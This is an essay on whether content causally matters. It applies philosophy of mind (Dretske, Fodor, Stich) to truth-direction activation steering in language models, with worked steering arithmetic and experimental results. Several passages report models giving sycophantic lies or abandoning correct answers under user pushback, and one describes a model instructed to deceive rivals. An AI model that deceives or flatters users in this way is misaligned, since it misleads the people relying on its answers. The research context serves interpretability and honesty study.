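# Content epiphenomenalism and activation steering: do a model's attitudes cause behavior through their content?

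## What does it mean for a belief to cause behavior through its content?

Content epiphenomenalism is the view in philosophy of mind that beliefs, desires and similar states exist and cause behavior, but never because of what they are about. The word "epiphenomenon" comes from medicine, where it means a symptom of a disease. William James applied it in 1890 to mental events that have causes but no effects, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Mental Causation*.

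Hardly anyone defends epiphenomenalism outright. Philosophers mostly raise it as an objection, arguing that someone else's theory implies that the mind causes nothing. Baysan's *Rejecting Epiphobia* quotes Jerry Fodor, who named the fear of epiphenomenalism "epiphobia" and wrote that if his wanting something is not literally responsible for his reaching for it, then "it's the end of the world". The ordinary distinction between an action and a mere movement also depends on whether mental states cause behavior. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, a wink differs from a blink because an intention causes the wink.

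The same question now arises about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Researchers can find a pattern of numbers inside a model that differs between true and false statements. When they add that pattern to the model's internal state while it runs, its answers change. Adding the pattern caused the change, but it is much less clear that it did so because of what the pattern meant. Philosophers developed the vocabulary for asking this question with people in mind.

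### One belief, its content and its vehicle

A summary of the problem on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, describes a woman who believes that the water in a bucket is frozen and puts the bucket over a fire. Her belief is a propositional attitude, which is a state, such as believing or wanting, directed at a proposition that can be true or false. Hoping or fearing that the water is frozen would be a different attitude to the same proposition.

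The content of her belief is what she believes, and it determines when the belief is true. Her belief is true if the water in that bucket is frozen and false otherwise. A desire also has content, which determines when the desire is satisfied.

This content must have a vehicle, which is the philosophers' term for the physical or computational item that has the content. Here the vehicle is presumably some arrangement of cells and activity in the woman's brain. Vehicle and content have different features. The arrangement in her brain is not cold, for example, and the proposition that the water is frozen has no location in her skull. Different vehicles can also have the same content, as when pencil marks and pixels carry one message. A vehicle need not be a raw physical thing. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, notes that describing something as a symbol or as a node in a network already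 abstracts from a good deal of physical detail. In a language model the vehicle is usually a list of numbers, which is at least one level of description above the voltages in the chips.

Everyday explanations of behavior often cite the content of a person's beliefs. For example, a woman put a bucket over the fire because she believed the water in it was frozen. A belief that the water was steaming hot would not explain her action. Content also helps explain behavior that isn't done for a reason. The Encyclopedia.com entry compares a man who decides not to enter a room because he believes there is a snake in it with one who starts to quiver because he fears there is. The second man doesn't decide to quiver, but "snake" is as essential to explaining his quivering as it is to explaining the first man's decision.

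### Events cause things, and only some of their properties matter

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example that most later discussions use. A soprano sings a high passage and a glass shatters. Her words mean something, perhaps a plea to a lover, but "their meaning is irrelevant to their having this effect" (quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*). The pitch and loudness of her voice break the glass, and it would also have broken if she had sung the same notes on a nonsense syllable.

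The singing caused the shattering, but only some of its properties had anything to do with the result. A property of a cause is causally relevant when the cause has the effect because it has that property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) illustrates this with a square paperweight that falls into soft clay. The paperweight's shape accounts for the outline of the dent and its mass for the depth, while its color and price account for neither.

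A property of a cause is therefore relevant only to particular effects. Suppose the soprano is calling for help in Italian, and a stagehand who knows Italian runs to fetch a doctor. The meaning of her words appears to matter much more here than their exact pitch. A skeptic will answer that the sound reached the stagehand as pressure waves, that every later step in his ear and brain was also physical, and that the meaning didn't cause him to run, just as it didn't break the glass. The dispute about content is over whether the skeptic is right.

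Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, collects two more analogies for the worry. Dretske, who did not accept the conclusion, described the worry that the fact that a state is a belief might have as little to do with what it causes as a brick's having been made in Hoboken has to do with its breaking a window. In the other analogy, a shopkeeper accepts a twenty-dollar bill because of how it looks, and a good counterfeit buys the same groceries, so whether the bill is genuine seems to have no effect on the sale.

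Donald Davidson rejected the question. He held that events cause what they cause however they are described, and that asking whether an event did so "as" mental or "as" physical adds nothing. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, one might as well ask whether an effect came from the cause's being described in English or in German. Most critics thought this missed the point, and the paperweight example suggests why. The paperweight made the dent under any description, but the dent is square because the paperweight is square. A theory that can't account for the dent's shape leaves out an easily checked fact.

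### What the view claims, and two views it is easy to confuse with it

In a 1925 definition quoted in the Encyclopedia.com entry, C. D. Broad described epiphenomenalism as the claim that mental events either cause nothing or act as causes "in virtue of their physiological characteristics" and not their mental ones. Content epiphenomenalism applies the second, milder option to content. It holds that states with content cause behavior, but never because of their content. On this view, the woman's belief made her lift the bucket onto the fire because it was a certain pattern in her brain, and the fact that the pattern was about ice contributed nothing.

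Content epiphenomenalism differs from eliminativism, the view that there are no beliefs. Eliminativists deny that beliefs cause anything, just as people who deny that there are witches deny that witches cause crop failures. Baysan doesn't count this as epiphenomenalism because the denial is trivial. A content epiphenomenalist thinks that the woman has the belief, that it may well be true, and that it helped to get the bucket onto the fire.

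It also differs from the claim that conscious experience has no effects, which T. H. Huxley defended in 1874. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that animals, and presumably people, are conscious automata, which have an inner life but whose behavior is determined by physical processes alone. Modern versions concern the felt quality of experience. In Baysan's example, when Hilda touches a hot stove, the painfulness of her pain plays no part in her saying "ouch". Someone could accept this about pain and still hold that Hilda's belief that the stove is hot keeps her hand away because of its content. Someone could also hold the reverse. Because the two claims are independent, we can investigate whether content causes a language model's behavior without knowing whether the model has any experience.

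Baysan discusses a worry that applies only to wide content, the kind that depends partly on things outside the thinker, and admits to not knowing what could motivate the broader claim that no content causes behavior. Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, describe an argument that could motivate it. Cognitive scientists widely assume that the brain produces behavior by computing, and that computations are not sensitive to what the computed items mean. Some people infer that meaning makes no causal difference. Harbecke and Shagrir reject this inference and reply to it. Applied to people, the argument depends on a contested theory of the brain. Applied to a language model, its first premise needs no such theory, because the model is a computer program.

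### The soprano question, put to a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic training is to predict the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them using the other tokens. The numbers at a given layer while the model processes a text are its activations. (Its weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay fixed while it runs.) To find out what information the activations carry, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some feature of the text from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows only that the information is there. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, stress that a model may encode information that doesn't affect its output, and that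 researchers have to intervene to find out whether it does. One such intervention is activation steering, in which researchers add a scaled vector to the activations while the model runs. If they add a truth direction, along which the activations for true and false statements separate, the model may start answering as though a false statement were true.

Millière and Buckner call information that a model encodes but never uses "epiphenomenal". This is a stronger charge than content epiphenomenalism, because it means the vehicle itself does nothing. If steering along a direction changes the output, that direction can make a difference, and the stronger charge fails. The result doesn't count against content epiphenomenalism, which is the view that the vehicle has effects but not because of its content.

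The added vector's pitch-like properties are geometrical: its length, its angles to other vectors in the network, and the layer where it is added. Its meaning, if it has one, is that it stands for truth. Someone with the weights and the input could calculate the model's next word from the geometry alone, without knowing that the vector had anything to do with truth. This seems to count against the meaning having any effect on the output.

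One reason to think content does matter is that researchers use it to predict what steering will do. They find a truth direction by sorting statements into true and false, and they expect a particular change in the model's answers because of what they take the direction to represent. By contrast, the meaning of the words a soprano sings doesn't help anyone predict that her voice will break a glass. But successful prediction doesn't show that content is a cause. The letter stamped on a tuning fork is an excellent guide to which glass the fork will set ringing, even though the stamp doesn't cause the ringing. A stronger condition is needed, and Fodor, for one, asked for causal relations among states that match the logical and evidential relations among their contents.

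The comparison with the soprano also fails in one respect. She can sing the same notes with different words, which is how we know that the words were irrelevant. It is hard to do the equivalent to a network, because if the vector and all the weights that act on it stay the same, so does the vector's role in the network. If that role is part of what gives the vector its content, nobody can remove the content and leave the geometry in place. A defender of content will say that this is why the soprano is a poor model for minds, while a skeptic will say that the geometry alone caused the behavior anyway.

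All of this assumes that the vector has content. According to Millière and Buckner, probes and interventions can show that an activation pattern carries information and affects behavior, but they do not by themselves show that the pattern can be correct or incorrect, as the woman's belief about the bucket can. Whether models have attitudes is a further dispute. Millière and Buckner survey several positions, including the view that talk of a model's beliefs is a category error, a cautious view that models have real representations that may fall short of beliefs, and David Chalmers's proposal to look for "generalized" attitudes that leave out what is special to human believing and wanting.

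### Why eliminativists have a stake in the answer

Folk psychology is the everyday way of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft, 1994) describes eliminativists as regarding it as a radically false theory and concluding that the beliefs it posits do not exist. The usual comparison is with phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

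Neural networks came into this debate early. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, eliminativism is true. On their account, folk psychology is true of a network only if the network contains functionally discrete states, so that it can gain or lose a single belief, and each state can be interpreted as having a particular content. These states must also help cause other attitudes and behavior, and a belief must have its effects because it is that particular belief.

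Ramsey and colleagues gave the example of a small network with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to judge sixteen propositions, including that dogs have fur, until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also judged "Cats have legs" correctly, though that proposition wasn't in its training set. But every weight helped to store many propositions, so they thought it made no sense to ask whether the stored belief that dogs have fur had played a part in a given answer. We ask such questions about people all the time. For example, Alice goes to her office wanting both to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would have been enough to take her there. Folk psychology assumes that there is a fact about which desire made her go.

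Steering is a weaker answer to them than it first appears. Researchers can pick out a direction in a network far larger than theirs, push the activations along it and change the network's answers. But a truth direction is a poor candidate for any one belief, because by definition it runs through the activations for a whole range of statements. It is closer to a mark of assent that could go on any of those statements than to the belief that dogs have fur.

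Suppose that researchers got past this and found a separate state for each belief. Whether those states cause behavior through their content would still be an open question. If a scientist stimulated the right spot in Alice's brain and she set off for the office, that would show that she has an inner state that sends her there. Folk psychology makes a stronger claim, that her desire took her to the office because it was a desire to send e-mail and she believed she could do that from there. Its generalizations also depend on content. In an example from Ramsey and colleagues, anyone who thinks that mountain snow delays the train, and then becomes convinced that it has snowed there, will typically expect a late train. This generalization doesn't mention neurons or vectors, and it covers people whose brains differ in many ways. If content has no causal role, folk psychology was right that behavior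 has inner causes but wrong about why they have their effects.

Dretske thought that loss would be fatal, and wrote that any theory on which meaning is not causally relevant "can be rejected at the outset". *Dretske and the causality of reasons* defends a softer view, that reasons can make behavior intelligible without being among its causes. Suppose a man is on his way to help a friend when his wife asks him to post a letter, and he posts it. If a judge asks why he was at the postbox, "I was on my way to my friend" is a good answer, although his wife's request moved him to post the letter. This may be right, but it gives up a good deal. Many considerations would make Alice's trip to the office intelligible, and folk psychology was supposed to identify which of them made her go.

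## What happens when a truth direction is added to a model's activations?

To steer a model with a truth direction, researchers start with statements labeled true or false, such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada" (true) and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" (false). They run the model on each statement and record its activation at one layer and one token. They usually choose the last token, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole statement. The activation is a vector from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. In a model with 8 billion weights, this vector may contain 4,096 numbers.

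They then average the vectors for the true statements, average the vectors for the false ones, and subtract:

v = μ(true) − μ(false)

The result is a difference-of-means direction. It points from the center of the false statements to the center of the true ones, and finding it takes no training. To use it, researchers run the model on a new text, stop at a chosen layer and token, and replace the activation h that they find there with

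h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes toward "false". The remaining layers run as usual on the altered vector. Researchers then compare the model's output with its output without the edit, often using the probabilities of two next tokens, such as "TRUE" and "FALSE".

Suppose activations have only two numbers. The true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1), so v is (2, 0). Suppose also that the later layers produce "TRUE" whenever the first number is above 2, halfway between the averages. A false statement with the activation (1.2, 0.7) falls below this threshold, so the model outputs "FALSE". Adding αv with α = 1 changes the activation to (3.2, 0.7), and the model outputs "TRUE". The second number, which might carry other information, such as the statement's topic, doesn't change. With α = 0.3 the first number would reach only 1.8, and the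 answer would stay the same. With α = 10 it would reach 21.2, far beyond anything a real statement produces, and the effect on the later layers of a real network would be hard to predict.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation for why a network trained to predict the next token separates true statements from false ones. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, a model can predict the following text more accurately by distinguishing the two. They trained a one-layer model on artificial data with this pattern. It memorized individual facts within a few training steps, and much later began to separate true statements from false ones along a direction in its activations.

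### Turning "FALSE" into "TRUE"

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used difference-of-means directions to reverse the verdicts that Meta's LLaMA-2 language models gave on simple statements. They wrote the statements from templates about city locations, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers.

Marks and Tegmark first had to find out where to intervene. They gave the 13-billion-weight model a prompt that ended "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then, one layer and one token at a time, they swapped in the activation the model had produced when the prompt said "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Swaps at the city's name changed the answer, as expected, and so did swaps at the very end of the prompt, where the answer was already readable. Swaps at the end of the statement and its period also changed it. Marks and Tegmark guessed that the model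 stores the statement's truth value there, so they steered at those tokens.

In the main test, the researchers took a direction from one topic and tried it on another. The prompt gave two Spanish words with translations, each labeled "TRUE" or "FALSE", and then an unlabeled translation. They added the direction when that translation was false and subtracted it when it was true. They scaled each direction so that adding it once to the average activation for false statements gave the same output from the matching probe as the average activation for true statements.

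Their score measures how far steering moves the model's average answer toward the opposite verdict, as a fraction of the gap between its average answers for false and true statements. Suppose P(TRUE) minus P(FALSE) averages −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones, a gap of 1.2. If steering raises the average for false statements to +0.3, it has moved by 0.9, and the score is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. A score of 0 means steering had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones without steering, or labels true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it labels false ones without steering. The table gives some of the scores for two model sizes.

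| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
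| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction taken from sentences about cities therefore changed most of the smaller model's verdicts about Spanish. Even a direction taken from sentences like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" scored 0.71 and 0.79 in that model. A vector that encoded only information about geography or arithmetic probably could not do this.

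The direction might still encode something other than truth. The one in the last row of the table comes from text with no truth labels, which Marks and Tegmark sorted by whether the final token was the most likely one or the hundredth most likely. It worked surprisingly well, perhaps because true translations are also much more probable than false ones (the correlation is 0.95). The truth directions can't encode only probability, since probes trained on this text did worse than chance on some statements whose truth doesn't match their probability. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but "France" is the country that the model rates most likely to follow "not in". The steering test, however, used only the Spanish statements, where the true ones are also more probable. Marks and Tegmark also concede that statements this simple can't separate what is true from what people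 commonly believe.

### Why a good classifier can be a poor lever

Logistic regression is a standard way to train a probe. In the 13-billion-weight model, its directions classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as difference-of-means directions did, but had far less effect when used for steering. In the larger model, the difference in steering was much smaller, and the logistic regression directions sometimes had more effect when used to make the model treat true statements as false. Logistic regression finds the combination of activation values that best separates true statements from false ones, which may not be the direction in which activations change with a statement's truth.

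In the two-number example, suppose that some other feature, such as how formal the wording is, tends to raise both numbers together, whether or not the statement is true. A high first number could then indicate a true statement or a formal one. A good classifier corrects for this by subtracting some of the second number. If each number has a variance of 1 within each class and their covariance is 0.5, the best direction for classifying is (2, −1), although true and false statements differ on average only in the first number. With Marks and Tegmark's scaling, the push is (1.6, −0.8) instead of (2, 0). It moves the first number less and lowers the second for a reason unrelated to truth. In a space with thousands of dimensions, corrections like this can make up most of the push.

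The direction that classifies best is generally Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. Marks and Tegmark proved that logistic regression finds this direction when each class is normally distributed with the same Σ.

In a later study, *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations. To test a probe's direction, they took the activation for one person's name and replaced its component along that direction with another person's. They then measured the squared error between the decade the model predicted and the second person's birth decade. With an ordinary least-squares probe, the error was 13.7, the same as without the intervention. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights reduced it to 7.1, although it fit the birth years less accurately. A direction optimized for the intervention itself reduced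 it to 6.4.

Their explanation is short enough to state in full. Along each principal axis of the activations, the weight that the probe learns is

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. Without a penalty, an axis along which the activations barely vary has a tiny denominator. A slight accidental correlation with birth year is then enough to give it an enormous weight, even if the network makes no use of it. As λ grows, the direction approaches the plain covariance with the target, and for a true/false label this is the same direction as the difference of means. So it makes sense that differences of means steer well, although they needn't be the best choice, since Emneby and colleagues found that the heaviest penalties made steering worse again.

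### Steering answers to open questions

Labeling a statement "TRUE" is a narrow behavior. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to change the answers a model gave in its own words. They used TruthfulQA, 817 questions written to attract answers based on common misconceptions. Probes on LLaMA-7B's internal activations told true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the questions. Li and colleagues took this to suggest that the model had information it wasn't using.

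They intervened on attention heads, the components of each layer that move information between tokens. They ranked the heads by how accurately a probe on each could separate true answers from false ones. The best probe was 83.3 percent accurate. At every token of the answer, they added ασθ to the output of each of the top 48 heads, where θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α sets the strength of the intervention.

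With α = 15 and directions found from only 5 percent of the questions, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 30.5 to 43.5 percent. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, it rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. Differences of means again did better than probe directions. In a comparison on LLaMA-7B with more data, the score was 42.3 percent with differences of means, 34.8 percent with probe directions and 31.2 percent with random directions. The score has to include informativeness because "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and stronger steering made the model give that answer more often.

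The intervention adds the same vectors whatever the question is, so Li and colleagues could also build them permanently into the model's weights. This also means that the vectors at most favor true answers in general. When the steered model answers that medieval scholars thought the Earth was round, that information has to come from the rest of the network. The vectors shift a head's activity by fifteen standard deviations, far outside its normal range, whereas Marks and Tegmark moved activations roughly the distance that separates ordinary true and false statements. Li and colleagues say that they make no claims about what the intervention does to the model's internal representations.

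A more recent experiment suggests that the effect does not extend to honesty in general. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering Google's Gemma-3 along the same kind of direction made its answers more accurate but did little to stop it from changing them when a user pushed back.

### General and specific truth directions

The early studies left it unclear whether a model has one truth direction or many. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model has both a general truth direction and more specific ones. They collected statements that were true or false by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within a fiction or as ethical judgments, along with sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five kinds of statement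 worked well on the other four but did little better than chance on the sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all five kinds and the sycophantic lies together worked on all of them.

To separate the general directions from the specific ones, the researchers trained a probe on all the domains together, then deleted its direction from the activations so that true and false statements no longer differed along it. They repeated this on what was left, which produced several orthogonal directions that each distinguished true from false in every domain. They also removed directions shared by only some of the domains, then trained probes on one domain at a time. These last directions were accurate in their own domain and mostly close to chance in the others.

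They then steered Llama-3.1-8B with 14 domain-specific directions and one general one, adding each at layer 15. The test was a set of 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question they calculated

diff = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

and measured how much steering changed it. The domain-specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. In other words, the ratio of the two probabilities rose by about 5 percent in one case and fell by about 7 percent in the other. The effective directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable and helped the wrong one more.

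Ying and colleagues give two possible reasons. First, the test was purely factual, which suited many of the specific directions, while the general direction mixes factual truth with whatever distinguishes sycophantic answers. (The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one.) Second, the general direction may be a kind of average that a probe can find but the model doesn't use, so that only the specific directions affect its output. The second explanation would matter more here, because it would mean that the direction most likely to represent truth in general doesn't cause true answers. But the evidence for it is weak, because it comes from one small model and one type of question, the effects are slight, and the directions came from trained probes, which can steer badly for the reasons already given.

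The choice of layer also matters. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on plain statements about cities. From layer 4 the probes classified these statements almost perfectly, but between layers 4 and 10 they labeled true negated statements as false and false ones as true. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. The study didn't test steering, but a vector taken from layer 6 would probably represent something like "this city goes with this country", which matches truth for plain statements but not for negated ones.

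### What the edit shows, and three ways to read it

In each of these experiments, the researchers ran the same model on the same text and changed only certain activations, and the output changed. This is good evidence that the edited activations are a cause of the output, and equally good evidence when the output gets worse, as with Ying and colleagues' general direction. It doesn't show what the edit did to the model. Suppose a steered model labels the false statement "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" as "TRUE".

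The edit may have changed the model's belief, if it has beliefs, so that it now takes "silla" to mean "neighbor". Two facts support this reading. Marks and Tegmark edited the activations at the end of the statement, before the point where the model answers, and their directions worked across unrelated topics. But a change of belief should affect more than the label. For instance, the model should also mistranslate a sentence about a chair, and a single TRUE-or-FALSE question can't show whether it would.

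Steering may instead have changed only the model's notion of what to assert. People can say that "silla" means "neighbor" without believing it, and some truth directions come from data that fit this reading better. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, instructed models to support or refute a given statement and recorded the activations just before the reply. The difference between these activations distinguishes a model about to say something true from one about to say something false, and the model presumably had the same information about the statement in both cases. Steering along these directions reliably flipped the models' outputs. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, found something similar for other behaviors, such as mentioning dogs or refusing a request. Steering with vectors taken from the last token of a prompt, just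 before the model responded, succeeded 48 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for vectors averaged over finished responses.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game to distinguish directions that track the truth from directions that track the answer a model is supposed to give. The prompt tells a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report honestly to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the two answers are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. A probe also trained on conversations with rivals has to track the truth. In a version of Gemma-2-9B instructed to deceive rivals, the direction from the probe trained on both was much better at reading the truth but much worse at steering. When the bit was 1, steering along it varied the share of honest answers to rivals only between 37 and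 52 percent, compared with 16 to 93 percent for the ally-only direction. A probe trained on simple statements about cities and Spanish words could also be tracking either, because nothing in those statements gives the model a reason to affirm what is false.

The third possibility is that the edit favored one answer regardless of the statement. If adding v makes the token "TRUE" more likely after any statement, and subtracting it makes "FALSE" more likely, Marks and Tegmark would have seen high scores in both directions. The city sentences used to compute the vector contained neither word, which makes a direct push toward the token less likely, but later layers might still turn the vector into one. Jayabahu picked new letters to stand for 0 and 1 on every trial, which rules out a preference for one letter but not for the answer "1". Jayabahu points out that adding the same push on every trial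 can't distinguish a preference for "1" from real use of the truth.

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged the differences between a model's activations for correct and wrong answers and added the resulting vector to Gemma-3-4B. The vector favored whichever answer the model had already given the higher probability, even when that answer was wrong. On this account, the vector strengthens the model's existing preference, and it looks like a truth direction because models usually prefer true answers. This fits Ying and colleagues' finding that their domain-specific directions helped most on questions where the model was already confident of the correct answer and hardly at all where it favored the wrong one. It fits Marks and Tegmark's results less well. A vector that only strengthened existing preferences would have made the model more certain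 that false translations were false, but theirs moved it most of the way to calling them true.

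## If a model only does arithmetic on vectors, how could meaning matter?

Whichever reading of the "silla" result is right, everything that happened inside the steered model was arithmetic. The later layers multiplied the altered vector by matrices and applied fixed functions to the results. They would have done the same with any vector containing those numbers, whatever it meant. A computer's operations depend on the form of its internal states and never on their meaning, so the meaning seems to have no effect on what the computer does. This worry is older than language models and applies to computers of every kind.

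### The formality condition

Jerry Fodor accepted this description of computers and thought that the mind is a kind of computer. His 1980 paper, *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*), sets out what he called the formality condition, under which mental processes have access only to the formal properties of mental representations. By "formal" he meant "not semantic", in that we can specify a formal operation without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. He admitted that this was vague and fell back on the metaphor that formal operations apply to symbols because of their shapes.

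One of Fodor's examples is a machine that answers baseball questions. Someone asks it which National League pitcher has had the most wins since Dizzy Dean, and it types out that Robin Roberts won 28. The programmer may read this as a statement about Roberts, but Fodor wrote that the reading is "no business of the machine's", because it has no effect on the machine's computations. He made the same point about a program by Terry Winograd that rearranged imaginary toy blocks and discussed them in something like English. Winograd had set up the program's memory as though the blocks existed, so all its "beliefs" were false, but this made no difference to how it ran.

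The formality condition also applies to representations without a grammar. Fodor counted rotating an image as a formal operation, though an image has no obvious syntax. The vectors in a language model have no obvious syntax either, and multiplying one by a matrix is formal in his sense.

Fodor thought psychologists should still consider content. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he didn't want to marry anyone he thought of as his mother. To explain why he married her, we need to know how he thought of her. Fodor suggested that thoughts with different contents also differ in form, and that this difference in form lets them have different effects.

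He conceded that thoughts with the same form sometimes differ in content. Suppose Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill". Their thoughts are about different people, and one may be true and the other false, yet both men may go to bed. Here their behavior correlates with the form of their thoughts, not the content. A skeptic will ask why we should think content has any more influence on behavior in cases where form and content vary together.

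### Keeping the syntax and dropping the content

Stephen Stich took the skeptic's side in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), where he proposed a Syntactic Theory of the Mind. On this theory, psychologists pair each cognitive state with an abstract syntactic object, such as a formula, which doesn't need to mean anything. They then use the syntax of these objects to describe how the states interact with one another, with stimuli and with behavior. Devitt's *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways* (1991) compares the theory with the formality condition.

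Stich describes Mrs. T, an elderly woman whose memory was failing. She would still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but she could no longer say what an assassination was, or whether McKinley was dead. It is unclear whether she believed that McKinley was assassinated. Stich thought that such cases make content too vague for a science to rely on, because what someone believes depends on so many of their other beliefs. A psychologist with a syntactic theory doesn't have to decide what Mrs. T believed, and can say instead that a certain formula is still in place but has lost most of its connections.

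Egan (1989) replied that syntactic theories capture no generalizations that content-based theories miss, and that syntactic theories seem unable to capture a large class of regularities in behavior. For example, the everyday generalization about mountain snow and late trains covers people whose brains store the same belief in different formulas, while a purely syntactic theory may need a separate generalization for each formula. This is a good reason to keep content in psychology, but it doesn't settle whether content causes anything, because a way of sorting states can be useful without picking out the properties that give them their effects.

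### The argument restated for a network

A typical step in a language model looks like this, leaving out some details:

h′ = h + W₂σ(W₁h)

Here h is the activation at one token, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Attention also consists of matrix products and a fixed function. When researchers steer the model before this step, the first product becomes

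W₁(h + αv) = W₁h + αW₁v

The truth direction adds only the term αW₁v to the input of σ, and that term depends only on the numerical values of α, W₁ and v. If a random number generator had happened to produce the same v, the model's output would be the same.

The argument that meaning doesn't affect what a model writes has two premises. The first is that every step of the computation depends only on the numbers in the vectors, not on what the vectors mean. The second is that a property of a state affects the output only if some step depends on that property. If both are true, the meaning of a vector has no effect on the output.

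Schweizer argues in *Cognitive Computation sans Representation* that the physical properties of brains and computers are responsible for everything they do, and that content is a gloss theorists add from outside. Schweizer includes neural networks on the grounds that they stay within the standard theory of computation, which requires only rules that a machine can follow without knowing what its symbols mean.

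The premise about numbers is hard to deny, at least when applied to language models. The other is much less certain, and Fodor in effect rejects it.

### How form can follow meaning

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor listed three conditions that a psychology's states must meet for it to count as endorsing beliefs and desires. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) quote them in full in *Staving Off Catastrophe*. The states must be "semantically evaluable", meaning they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. They must also have causal powers, and the generalizations implicit in everyday psychology must be largely true of them.

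A state could be true or false and also have effects without the two being connected, as with the soprano's words and the glass. The condition about everyday psychology supplies the connection. In the case of the snow and the train, people's beliefs imply that the train will be late and also cause them to expect that it will be. If generalizations like this are largely true, then causal relations among states correspond to logical and evidential relations among their contents, which is called semantic tracking.

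It may seem mysterious that a machine without access to meaning could do this. But consider two rules for writing symbols:

- Forward rule: from "P" and "if P then Q", write "Q".
- Backward rule: from "Q" and "if P then Q", write "P".

A clerk could follow either rule without knowing what the letters stand for. A network could too. Let p, q and c be 1 when "P", "Q" and "if P then Q" are present, and 0 when they are absent. Then a single unit can carry out each rule:

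forward: q = max(0, p + c − 1)

backward: p = max(0, q + c − 1)

The weights, the threshold and the nonlinear function are the same, and the units differ only in what connects to what.

Now let "P" mean that it snowed on the mountain and "Q" mean that the train is late. If the conditional is true, there are three possibilities: snow and a late train, no snow and a late train, and no snow and a punctual train. The premises of the forward rule are both true only in the case with snow and a late train, and its conclusion is true there too. The premises of the backward rule are both true in the two cases with a late train, but in one of them it didn't snow, so the rule takes the machine from truths to a falsehood. Unlike the backward rule, the forward rule preserves truth whatever "P" and "Q" mean.

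A designer who wants the machine to draw good conclusions will therefore install the forward rule. Kuczynski describes a physical environment in which "P" always follows "(P or Q) and not Q". Physics causes every step, but an engineer has arranged the environment so that the steps are also logically valid. Fodor wrote that syntax might determine a symbol's effects much as "the geometry of a key determines which locks it will open" (quoted in Figdor 2008, *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*).

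This explains how form and meaning can correspond, and it lets meaning help explain why a machine has one rule instead of another. But once the machine has the forward rule, it runs on form alone, so a skeptic can still say that meaning does nothing while the rule runs.

### Laws with exceptions

Fodor answered the skeptic in *Making Mind Matter More* (1989) by arguing that a property is causally responsible for an effect if it figures in a causal law that covers the case. The law can have exceptions. In an example from *Psychosemantics*, a meandering river erodes its outside bank, other things being equal. It won't do so if it dries up or if someone lines the bank with concrete, but these exceptions don't show that meandering has nothing to do with erosion.

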